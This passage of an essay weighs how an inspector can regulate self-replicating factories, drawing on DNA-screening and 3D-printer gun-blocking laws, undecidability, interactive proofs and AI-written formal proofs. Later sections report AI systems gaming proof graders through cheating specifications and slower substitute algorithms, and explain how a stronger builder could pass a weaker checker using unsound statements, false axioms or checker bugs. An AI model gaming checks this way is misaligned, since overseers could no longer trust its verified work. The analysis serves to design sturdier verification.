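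The policy doesn't cover researchers without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap, and ChinaTalk described bills on screening in both chambers. In August 2026, Britain was considering a legal duty to screen but had issued only guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

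The other practice is newer. In May 2026 New York enacted the first law requiring 3D printers for homes and offices to block the printing of guns. Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) describes the idea as comparing every file with a digital library of firearm parts and rejecting those that are too similar. The requirement will take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a panel of experts finds that the technology isn't ready.

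California followed on 26 September. Its law depends on a standard that ASTM International has not yet written. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the state's justice department must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standard exists. Once it does, the department must decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, and then has up to two years to publish detailed requirements. The restriction on sales begins a year after that. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the restriction may never take effect.

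Neither practice has a simple level to read. Comparing an item with a list always finishes, but the people who want screening care about what the item will do. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that the American standard for screening DNA was due to change on 13 October from checking resemblance to checking function. Companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. As of 2 October, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The obstacle is biological rather than logical, but the change resembles moving from counting a machine's parts to predicting its descendants.

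The same question applies to printer files, since whether a tube is part of a gun depends on what its owner attaches to it. 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills* reports that the electronics company Adafruit made this objection to early versions of the bills, arguing that shape alone can't reliably identify a firearm and that pipes, brackets and wheelchair parts could all set off the detector.

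A checker that has to judge resemblance or function will sometimes be wrong. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for each rate of missed violations, the information available to the checker sets a minimum rate of false refusals. When dangerous items are rare, most of the items that even a good checker stops are harmless. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches every dangerous order but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it stops 10 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

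In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim by 2030 for more than 80% of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These targets don't measure how well screening works now. Ray also warns against relying on error rates from before a gate was in use, because refusals can change what people submit next.

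Critics of both practices expect determined people to find ways round them. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study that found a gap in DNA screening software, which suppliers fixed before the study was published. Neither practice requires checks on existing equipment, so many of what the induction proof calls builders have no gate. The DNA policy covers new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. California's law exempts printers that people already own, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*.

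The DNA policy and the printer laws also face different objections. The American standards institute NIST has to put the DNA policy into effect quickly, without enough money set aside for it. Opponents of the printer laws worry about privacy if printers send people's designs to a remote server for analysis, and gun-rights groups say Americans have always been free to make their own firearms. The head of the Association of 3D Printing expects the printer laws to fail, although the association supports them, and called them "more of a political statement than anything else".

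### The cost of checking every build

An inspector reads a design once, but a gate has to check every product. Even with a limit of ten products per machine, a level-5 factory can have 111,110 descendants. An inspector who spent an hour on each would need more than fifty working years. Automatic gates divide the work, since none of them handles more than ten products, but somebody has to keep up to 11,111 gates in order, one for each machine above level 0. (If the machines took all their instructions from a central transmitter, one gate there might do.)

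Checking each machine should at least hardly slow the factory down. Schneider explains that the delay a monitor adds depends on how often it has to act. A monitor that must track every change in a program's state has to act at every instruction, which could slow the program badly. One that only controls access to files can act only when the program requests a file from the operating system, which adds little delay. A build gate would act once per machine, and a factory may carry out billions of instructions for each machine it completes.

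Refusing a machine late may be more expensive than refusing it early. A static check finds a problem before the program starts, but as Hamlen and colleagues point out, a monitor may find it arbitrarily late, when someone has to undo half-finished work. A factory might spend ten years making tools and parts for a machine that then fails its check. The company loses its investment, its customers get nothing, and a warehouse holds everything needed for a forbidden machine. Checking the description before assembly begins would save the assembly work, but the company would still have wasted ten years on tools and parts.

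Records would help the inspector notice such preparations. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, recommend that replicating systems produce audit trails. If each gate logged the builds it blocked, an inspector could identify and visit factories that repeatedly attempted forbidden builds.

A company can also reduce the risk of a late refusal by analysing its design first. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes that insert a monitor's checks into a program, and an analysis of the program can then remove the checks it shows to be unnecessary. In a factory, only the build instructions that the analysis can't clear would need a level check at run time. The company would also know before construction starts which products might be refused.

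## What is lost when only checkable designs are allowed

An inspector who accepts only designs in a restricted language, or only designs with proofs, will refuse some designs that comply. Supporters of such policies think companies can tolerate these refusals, but opponents think too much is lost. The number of refused designs matters less than whether the company can submit another design that does the same job, and how much longer or slower that design has to be.

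### A harmless factory the inspector must refuse

For any sound inspector, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a compliant design that the inspector can't accept. Suppose the inspector has a program V that takes a design and a certificate, always finishes, and either passes or fails the pair. The inspector accepts a design if V passes it with any certificate at all. Certificates are finite texts, so we can number them, and factory Q tries them in order:

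```
FACTORY Q
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if V passes Q with certificate c, build Q
```

Q generalises the factory that searches for a proof of its own compliance. If Q found a certificate that the inspector accepted, it would copy itself and so fail to comply. A sound inspector therefore accepts no certificate for Q, so Q searches forever and complies but never gets a permit.

Q consists of V's text and a short wrapper, so if V is n bits long, Q is a constant number of bits longer. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added another 938 to 949 characters. None of the checkers accepted its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden act within 100,000 steps. Adding Q to the accepted designs doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged checker omits another compliant design. Every sound checker omits infinitely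 many. If one omitted only finitely many, adding them all would produce a checker that confirms every compliant design, which is impossible.

Refusing Q loses nothing useful, because Q never builds anything. A company could make Q useful by having it build a harvester after each failed certificate. The inspector would still have to refuse the design, but the company could delete the search and resubmit, as it could with the factory that runs the inspector's program.

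A similar method works for every design that obeys the level rule, if the law accepts numbered gates that no machine can bypass. The numbers start at the factory's declared level and fall by one per generation, so no lineage of a compliant factory is long enough to run out of them. Apart from the gates, the factory builds what it would have built without them. For this rule, undecidability limits how the company can write a design but does not prevent any useful behaviour.

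### Languages that can't run their own programs

Enforcing some other rules does exclude behaviour that the rules allow. Suppose the law also requires the controller to finish its calculation for every order, and the inspector enforces this by accepting only programs in a total language such as LOOP. Then no accepted controller can perform certain calculations that always finish, such as taking any program in that language as input and running it.

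Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give a short proof. Number the programs of the language, and suppose that one of them, u, can run all the others. Given the number of a program f and an input x, u outputs f(x). Now define

p(x) = u(x, x) + 1.

If the language can add one, p is also a program in the language, so it has a number, k. Running p on k gives u(k, k) + 1. But u(k, k) is the output of program k on input k, which is p(k). So p(k) = p(k) + 1, which is impossible. A general language avoids this contradiction because p can run forever on input k.

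An ordinary language can express u, and u always finishes because every program it runs finishes. Adding u to the total language as a new instruction produces a larger total language, which still can't run all of its own programs.

The result needs a qualification. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program finishes. Each expression in F-omega has a type, which determines what inputs it can take, and the coded form of a program has a type too. The program p uses x twice, once as the code of a program and once as that program's input. The type checker doesn't have to allow this, so p may not be a program in the language, and the proof fails.

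The self-interpreter only recovers a program from its coded form. Mathematics and Computation's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs has an interpreter in this sense, though the construction admittedly abuses the definition. Ding and Zhang consider interpreters closer to everyday ones, which receive programs as plain text and check the types themselves. All programs then have the same form, and the contradiction returns if the language can also join two pieces of code. Limiting the number of steps partly avoids the problem, as in Greg Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*. Such an interpreter always finishes, but it may stop before it has a result.

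A similar proof shows that the level rule excludes universal constructors. If a level-5 machine could build every permitted machine, it could build a copy of itself, but the rule only lets it build machines of a lower level. As with F-omega, restricting the inputs helps. A level-5 constructor may build any machine of level 4 or lower, provided it first checks the levels on its tape. The owner therefore loses the machine that can build everything, but can still have a series of constructors, each able to build everything below its own level. Here, a generation counter serves the purpose of a step limit.

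### Blum's size theorem

Even when a total language can express a function, the program may have to be enormous. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains what it means for programmers. For any total language and any computable rate of growth, however steep, there is a function that the total language can express, but only with a program that is longer than the shortest one in a general language by at least that rate.

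For example, let the rate be n², and suppose that a thousand characters in a general language are enough to write the following program:

1. List all LOOP programs of up to a million characters, and number them.
2. Given an input i, run program number i on i and output its result plus one.
3. If the list has no program number i, output 0.

This program always finishes, because LOOP programs do. For every i on the list, its output on input i differs from the output of LOOP program number i on the same input. So no LOOP program of up to a million characters computes the same function. A longer one does, because the function is 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and a LOOP program can store those exceptions in a table. Replacing "a million" with "2¹⁰⁰⁰" barely lengthens the short program, but the LOOP version would then need more characters than there are atoms in the observable universe.

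Nobody needs this function, and most of its values would take too long to compute. The problem is milder in everyday programs. To find the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, a general program can keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. It finishes because their sum falls at every step. In LOOP, the programmer has to fix the number of rounds before the loop starts, and the sum of the two numbers is always enough. For 1,000,000 and 500,000, the general program subtracts once, while the LOOP program runs 1,500,000 rounds, only one of which does anything useful.

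A better total language would avoid much of this waste, but the programmer would still have to build a reason for stopping into the program. For a program that follows the Collatz sequence until it reaches 1, nobody knows a suitable limit on the number of rounds. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* describes another solution, from the proof system NuPRL, which keeps the proof that a program finishes separate from the program itself, so the program runs at full speed.

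A company may have a short, harmless program for which every proof that it finishes is too long to write down. This is because programs with valid proofs that they finish form a total language if we count the proof as part of the text, so Blum's theorem applies to the combined length of program and proof.

The levelled language avoids both this problem and the one about interpreters, because its control programs may calculate anything and run for ever. Its weakness is that a design must list every machine type. If customers can choose any combination of twenty optional features for a harvester, the design must list 2²⁰, or about a million, types. A control program that could calculate each harvester's description would need only the twenty options. A gate that reads the level of each finished harvester would remove the need for the list.

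### Measured losses

Pérez-Acle used tiny machines with three to five states to measure what a very crude policy refuses. The policy accepts a machine only if the forbidden act appears in none of its states. It accepts 71.9% of the 1,850 permitted three-state machines but only 47.3% of the permitted five-state machines, since a larger machine is more likely to have the forbidden act in a state it never enters.

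Pérez-Acle points out that undecidability doesn't cause these losses, because a graph algorithm can classify every machine of this size exactly. The refusals are also easy to fix. A permitted machine never performs the forbidden act, so its designer can replace that act with a harmless one, and the machine will pass and behave as before.

For the rule that published output must not depend on a secret, the crude policy accepts only machines that can't publish anything. It admits 35.3% of the permitted machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These percentages don't show whether a designer could fix a refused machine by deleting something unused. Under this rule, deleting unused parts doesn't help, because the policy forbids publishing altogether.

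For real programs, the best evidence comes from the eBPF verifier in Linux. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues tested that verifier, another automatic checker called PREVAIL, and their own tool, VEP, on 31 safe programs. VEP relies on annotations in which programmers state what is true at certain points in the program.

| Safe programs | Number | Accepted by Linux | Accepted by PREVAIL | Accepted by VEP |
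|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the Linux kernel | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| PREVAIL's test programs | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| String functions from the C library | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| A network filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 18 | 19 | 31 |

The Linux verifier refused 13 of the 31, or 42%, mainly because it handles loops badly. All three tools refused all ten unsafe programs. VEP needed about 250 lines of annotations for some 1,250 lines of code, and it generated the roughly 169,000 lines of proof automatically. So programmers could avoid all 13 refusals with moderate extra work and a better checker.

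The 42% refusal rate applies only to programs that Wu and colleagues selected for testing their own tool. A third of them are string functions, which are hardly typical kernel extensions. Collections of finished programs have the opposite bias because they lack the versions the verifier refused, which programmers usually rewrite or abandon.

### What full-rank machines are good for

The main attraction of full-rank machines is fast growth. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall imagines a microscopic robot arm that can place a hundred atoms a second and copy itself in about 28 hours. One arm would need more than 600 years to build a complex factory of two trillion atoms. If the arm and its copies first replicate for 17 generations, there are 131,072 arms after 472 hours, and together they can build the factory in another 42 hours, for a total of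 about three weeks.

This plan doesn't need full rank, because the copying stops after 17 generations. If the complex factory has level 5, the first arm can start at level 23 and give each copy a level one lower than its builder's. The last arms then have level 6 and may still build the factory. But if the rule measured levels by the number of atoms, the plan would be illegal, since the factory has 200,000 times as many atoms as an arm. So which useful designs the rule forbids depends heavily on how it defines a level.

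The same reasoning applies to industry on the Moon. Suppose that every machine above level 0 builds one machine a month, always one level below its own. Nothing wears out and materials never run short. After t months, the number of machines j levels below the first is the binomial coefficient "t choose j", so we can calculate when the total reaches a million:

| Level of the first machine | Time until there are a million machines |
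|---|---|
| 1 | 83,000 years |
| 2 | 118 years |
| 3 | 15 years |
| 5 | 43 months |
| 10 | 21 months |
| Full rank | 20 months |

The first row describes a fixed factory, whose products can't build anything. It can replace self-expanding industry only if the owner wants few machines or the factory is extremely fast. Sending a thousand such factories would still leave the owner waiting 83 years, and the launches would be very expensive. But a level 10 factory loses only a month compared with full rank. The 13 generations that Ellery and Eiben planned for their lunar base would also satisfy the level rule.

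A fixed factory can also be harder to recognise than it sounds. Freitas and Merkle describe a nanofactory of specialised devices, proposed by Eric Drexler. None of the devices can copy itself, but together they can make every device in the factory, so the factory can expand or build another. Hall calls a system self-replicating if something inside the system makes every kind of unit in it. An owner could therefore keep a factory fixed by having at least one essential kind of unit made only on Earth.

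The main loss from banning full-rank machines is permanent independence. Machines wear out, and under the level rule every replacement has a lower level than its builder, so a colony eventually needs a new top-level machine from outside. A company could delay this by declaring a level of 1,000, which the rule allows. But its machines could then multiply as fast as full-rank ones for a thousand generations, and the rule would protect nobody in practice. The highest level the law allows therefore matters more than the ban on full rank.

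Most of these benefits have yet to be realized. In *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, Friedman (1996) reported that his institute considered self-replicating systems a worthwhile project but had found no specific research that met its funding criterion.

Some people also want full-rank machines for defence. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had moved away from them largely for political reasons. He argued that people would still need them against malicious self-replicating devices. Defending machines need to multiply quickly, but those that start at level 20 can match a full-rank attacker of the same speed for twenty generations. They would be at a disadvantage only in a longer contest without fresh supplies.

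### Whether self-replication is the right thing to ban

Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication has little to do with danger, which would make the losses from the ban harder to justify. It compares two versions of a small factory. Version 1 takes in canisters of acetylene, turns it into tiny building blocks and assembles them into products. Version 2 takes in ready-made blocks and only assembles them. Both can make exactly the same range of products.

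Version 2 does perhaps a tenth of what version 1 does, which makes self-replication easier. It only has to put blocks together, so engineers could probably make it entirely of blocks, and it could then build itself. Version 1 would need about a hundred times as much machinery to copy itself. Yet a hostile government trying to master the technology would gain far more from version 1, because version 1 can start from raw chemicals. Foresight Institute concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a way to judge the risk of accidents or abuse.

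The example is a good objection to a rule based only on whether a machine can copy itself. Generation rank handles the example better because version 1 can build version 2, which can build itself. Version 1 therefore has full rank too, and the level rule excludes both. Rank still doesn't measure which version is more dangerous, and it doesn't help against a machine of rank 0 that makes weapons.

But the conclusion is too strong when applied to accidents. A fault in a machine that can't reproduce affects only that machine and its products, whereas a fault in a self-replicating machine may end up in a million copies. Both versions need outside supplies, which limits runaway growth, but that is a reason to control the supplies as well. A level rule limits how far machines can multiply, and the law needs other rules for what they make.

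### A test based on jobs

Counting the jobs that restrictions prevent would be a better test of whether they are too severe than counting refused designs, because many refused designs have acceptable substitutes. Before anyone chose a design language, factory operators would list the jobs that the inspector must allow. One group of engineers would then design a factory for each job without restrictions, and a second group would do the same in the restricted language or with proofs. The comparison would show which jobs the second group couldn't do, and how many extra hours, parts and months of running time the other jobs needed. A third group would try to get forbidden designs accepted, because a checker that refuses fewer designs is no better if it does so by accepting forbidden ones.

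Pérez-Acle recommends much the same starting point, a single application in which people can state precisely what the inspector must accept. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is close to a fair test for kernel programs, but a fair test would need jobs chosen by people with no stake in the checker. For factories, the clearest candidate for a job that the level rule makes impossible is a colony that must maintain itself for ever without deliveries. Opponents of the rule would have to show that someone needs such a colony, or find another job that no permitted design can do.

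## Whether a weaker inspector can rely on a stronger builder's proof

Pérez-Acle showed that when a permit covers a fixed number of steps, a checker that works alone and is always right must take about that many steps on some design. This limit applies only to a checker that gets no help, so it doesn't rule out a quick assisted check of a factory that will run for decades. The proof relies on a machine that runs the checker on its own design and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker asks the company questions, the machine must also compute the company's answers, and it may not have time.

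The company may lie to get a permit, though. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much an inspector can learn from a powerful but untrusted helper.

### Questions that expose a lie

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has limited time but can use coin tosses to ask questions the prover can't predict. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one.

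Suppose a factory has three switches, a, b and c, each set to 0 or 1. It builds a depot if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1. The company says that five of the eight settings lead to a depot. The inspector could try all eight, but trying every setting of a hundred switches would be hopeless, so the inspector uses a method that also works for many switches.

The condition is first written as the expression ab + c − abc, which equals 1 if the factory builds a depot and 0 if it doesn't. The company claims that its eight values add up to 5. Both sides calculate modulo the prime number 101, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

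In each round, the company sends a formula for one switch that adds up the results for every setting of the later switches. The inspector checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number the company is defending, then puts a random number from 0 to 100 into the formula. The company must defend the result in the next round.

| Round | Company's formula | Inspector's check | Random number | Next number to defend |
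|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | a = 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 7b + 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | b = 20 | 141, or 40 |
| 3 | 39 − 38c | 39 + 1 = 40 | c = 5 | −151, or 51 |

At the end, the inspector puts 7, 20 and 5 into the original formula and gets 140 + 5 − 700 = −555, which also leaves the remainder 51. The inspector accepts the claim after calculating the formula only once, using numbers that aren't possible settings of the switches.

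Now suppose the company claims that only four settings lead to a depot. It can't send a + 2, because 2 + 3 is not 4. It might send 2a + 1 instead, which passes the first check. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet only at a = 1. When the inspector picks 7, the company has to defend 15, although the true value is 9. Each later round gives the company another one-in-101 chance of escaping, so its chance of getting a false claim through all three rounds is at most about 3%. With a twenty-digit prime in place of 101, even a hundred rounds would leave it less than one chance in a billion.

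An inspector working alone gained nothing from coin tosses, but the inspector needs them here. If the company knew that the inspector would pick 7, it could send a false line that has the right value at 7 and tell the truth from then on.

### Small machines and large provers

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, the sum-check protocol. In 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of questions are the same. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can establish every "yes" to a verifier who has only polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

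One of them is whether a machine with m bits of memory ever builds a forbidden product. The machine can get from state u to state v in at most 2ᵏ steps exactly when it can get from u to some state w, and from w to v, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. Halving a path of 2ᵐ steps m times reduces it to single steps, which the inspector can check from the design. Writing out both halves would double the length of the formula at each stage, so the formula instead uses a clause that begins "for each of the two halves". The part of the formula that describes the path then grows only in proportion to m².

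The formula becomes arithmetic much as before. Multiplication replaces "for each", and the rule for "or" extends to "there is". If the machine can never reach a forbidden build, the result is 0, and the company defends that claim round by round. Shamir's protocol needs additional steps to keep the company's messages short. A single step can be the response to any order, so the conversation covers every possible sequence of orders. The inspector's work is polynomial in m and the length of the design.

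But the company's work still grows exponentially with m, because it has to add up results over all the machine's possible states to calculate its answers. An inspector can search a 30-bit machine without the company's help, and no company could calculate the answers for a 100-bit machine this way. The protocol is therefore useful only for machines too large for the inspector to search but small enough for the company to calculate the answers.

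Cryptographers have developed more practical relatives of Shamir's protocol, which some blockchains use. The company runs a program and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly, so an inspector could confirm the result of a thirty-year simulation without repeating it. Producing the certificate takes far more computing than running the program. Most of these systems also assume that the company can't solve certain mathematical problems, which is a risky assumption about a builder much more capable than everybody else. Shamir's protocol doesn't need this assumption, because a liar with unlimited computing power would still have to guess the inspector's random numbers.

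None of this helps with machines that have unlimited memory, but another result does apply to them. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of questions for which a verifier with polynomial time can confirm every "yes" by questioning several provers, who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. RE is the class of semi-decidable questions, which includes the halting problem. Two such provers could convince an inspector, in a short conversation, that a factory will eventually copy itself, even if it takes more steps than anyone could simulate. When the proof appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to hold up and considered it one of the century's biggest surprises in his field.

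The theorem has little practical use for the inspector. The provers need unlimited computing power, and no fixed amount of entanglement is enough for every case. More fundamentally, the provers can confirm violations, but an honest company needs them to confirm compliance. Compliance with the level rule isn't semi-decidable, so by the same theorem no protocol of this kind can confirm it for every compliant design.

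### Mathematics that outruns its readers

Engineers usually have a reason for thinking their design complies. If a company can turn that reason into an ordinary formal proof, it doesn't need a conversation with the inspector. By the end of 2026, there was good evidence that small checkers can check proofs from builders far stronger than the people who rely on the proofs.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem that an internal version of its Claude model had found. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps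 some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

Experts had already gone wrong on this problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, then withdrew it when a gap emerged within days. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a wider class of spaces, posted a paper claiming the same answer as Gallardo and Cowen.

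Claude's argument comes with a proof in Lean, so the inspector doesn't have to decide between Enflo and Claude by reputation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding that proof from 3,753 lines of source text and running it through three separate checkers, one each in C++, Rust and Lean. All three accepted it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. As a test, the auditors left one of these off the list of permitted axioms, and the Rust checker correctly rejected the proof.

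A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on its third day. Lean accepted the four final theorems, and two independent implementations repeated the check. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof of his own conjecture but considered it correct, and that a group of leading researchers had explained it.

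Formal proofs can also be too long for anyone to read. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in 2026 that people were very close to seeing an important result that is proved and verified but that no human can understand or explain.

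That would be acceptable for a factory inspector, who has to know that the factory complies but not why. These cases show that a checker can follow a builder's reasoning without being as capable as the builder. But they are easier than factory inspection in another respect. Each statement is short, and mathematicians had studied it for years before anyone proved it. A company's statement about a new factory would be longer, and perhaps only the company and the inspector would have read it.

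### Software that AI systems write and prove

Tests on software come closer to the inspector's situation. In one kind of test, an AI system receives a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and must write both the program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82.2% in the programming language Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny finds much of each proof automatically, whereas a Lean proof usually needs more detail from its author.

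Those tasks were mostly single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 whole projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. The systems had 90 minutes for each project, and a project counted as complete only if every specification had a proof. The best system, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, partly because it was often still writing proofs when the time ran out. Ten projects were not completed by any system, although stronger models have appeared since.

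GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so it failed on whole projects mainly because a few hard ones remained unproved. These tended to depend on an invariant that several parts of the program had to preserve together. A factory with many cooperating descendants would need such invariants. An inspector who demands a complete proof would have rejected the other 16 projects, even if some of the programs were correct.

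Both tests supplied the specifications. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without them, using 500 real problems reported in Python software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of these unaided and 95.1% when it received a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

Many of the model's own specifications were faulty, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues state that 56% passed their audit. But they also report that the specifications failed for 51% of the problems the model solved and 92% of the rest, which would mean that fewer than half passed. Either way, the model was much better at solving the problems than at stating precisely what a solution had to do.

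### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the inspector wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper also uses 182 cases, from a set of Dafny programs, where the specification and the plain-English description disagreed, and Dafny verified all of them.

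An inspector can make a similar mistake with the level rule. Suppose the inspector asks the company to prove that every descendant of its level-5 factory has a level below 5. That resembles the rule, but it allows the factory to build a level-4 depot that copies itself for ever. Every copy has level 4, so the proof is valid, yet the lineage never ends. The inspector should have asked for a proof that each machine has a lower level than its own builder.

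*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) applies the words "sound" and "complete" to specifications themselves. If a specification is unsound, a program can satisfy it without doing what people wanted, like the factory with the depots, so a forbidden machine can be approved with a valid certificate. If it is incomplete, a program that does what people wanted may fail to satisfy it, and the company may be denied a permit it should have had.

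Errors of this kind matter more when AI systems do most of the programming. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that people increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review, so only formal specifications can keep up with the volume when checking whether the code does what people intended. If a company lets the same AI system write the factory's control program, the specification and the proof, it removes the person most likely to notice that the specification is wrong.

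### A million washers

Even if the rule is stated correctly, it may fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose the law defines a machine's level as its number of parts. A company fits its factory with a million spare washers, and each factory builds copies of itself with one fewer washer. Every product has fewer parts than its builder, so the company can easily prove compliance. The lineage eventually ends, but if every factory builds one copy a month, there will be more than a million factories after twenty months, each with at least 999,980 spare washers.

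Even if the company doesn't intend this, design software that searches for the fastest-growing factory that passes inspection may well discover the washers by itself. If the law also sets a low maximum, a level stored in a numbered gate would be harder to exploit, because spare parts don't change the number.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues gives some idea of how AI systems behave when success is measured by a proof. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, the grader had rejected 14% as cheating. To prevent cheating, the researchers locked the specifications, allowed only approved axioms, and looked for definitions that made a proof trivial or made it apply to a different program from the one that would run. The cheating involved proofs rather than a level measure, but a company's software would have the same incentive to exploit any weakness in the definition of a level.

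Five other cases involved no cheating. The system replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved everything the specifications required, but none of the specifications covered speed. A builder can give up anything the inspector cares about but leaves out of the statement to be proved, if doing so makes the proof easier.

### Assumptions and faulty checkers

A proof may also depend on assumptions that the inspector hasn't noticed. Ma and colleagues kept their proofs manageable by using axioms to describe the existing functions that a program calls, instead of verifying those functions. If such an axiom is false, the program may fail despite its proof. If two axioms contradict each other, a builder can use them to prove anything, including that a self-copying factory complies.

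They tested each axiom by running the real function on random and specially chosen inputs, and discarded it if they found an exception. Their proofs were also about a translation of the program into another language, while the software that ran was in Python. They compared the two versions on at least 100,000 inputs, but such testing could miss differences. An inspector who accepts such a proof is therefore relying on both proof and testing.

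In mathematics, assumptions are usually easier to find because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Some assumptions still lie outside the formalised part of a proof. Infobae notes that one theorem in the work on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture depends on another group's result, which nobody had formalised.

Finally, the checker may contain mistakes, as the first proof checker for the eBPF verifier did, and one of them may let it accept an invalid proof. An honest builder is unlikely to write such a proof by chance, but a builder that tries millions of variants and keeps those that pass may find one without realizing it is invalid. The danger therefore grows with the builder's ability, even though a correct proof is equally easy to check whoever wrote it.

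### Several checkers and an outside statement

Running several checkers reduces this last danger, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them. The checkers should be written by different teams in different programming languages, as in the audit of the invariant subspace proof, since copies of one program share its mistakes. But every checker tests the proof against the same statement, without testing whether that statement is the right one, so all three in that audit would also have accepted a valid proof about the depots of level 4.

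The inspector should therefore write the statement, or at least make it final before the company starts looking for a proof. Proof-carrying code already works this way, since the operating system generates the proof obligation itself. Having the inspector write the statement can also help an honest company, because Claude Opus 4.8 solved more problems when someone else gave it a correct specification.

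Mathematicians have begun to write formal statements of problems before they are solved. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, part of a library of formal conjectures, stated the problem in Lean before Claude solved it. The statement requires the space to have at least two dimensions. Without this condition, a builder could have given a valid but worthless proof using a one-dimensional space, which contains no subspace except zero and itself.

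A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that, by Anthropic's account, no machine had checked that the Lean version matches the paper. A separate document lists differences between the two, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. The auditors at Go Check Yourself replaced each term in the final Lean statement with its definition and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. This took much less work than reading the whole proof, and a weaker inspector can do the same for any builder whose statement is short.

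### Testing a specification

Inspectors can test a specification before they rely on it by trying it on some designs that should pass and others that should fail. For the level rule, the small plant that counts down its products' levels should pass, and the version with two lines swapped should fail. A factory whose depots copy themselves should also fail, but an attempt to prove the statement about descendants below level 5 would succeed for this factory, immediately revealing the error in the specification.

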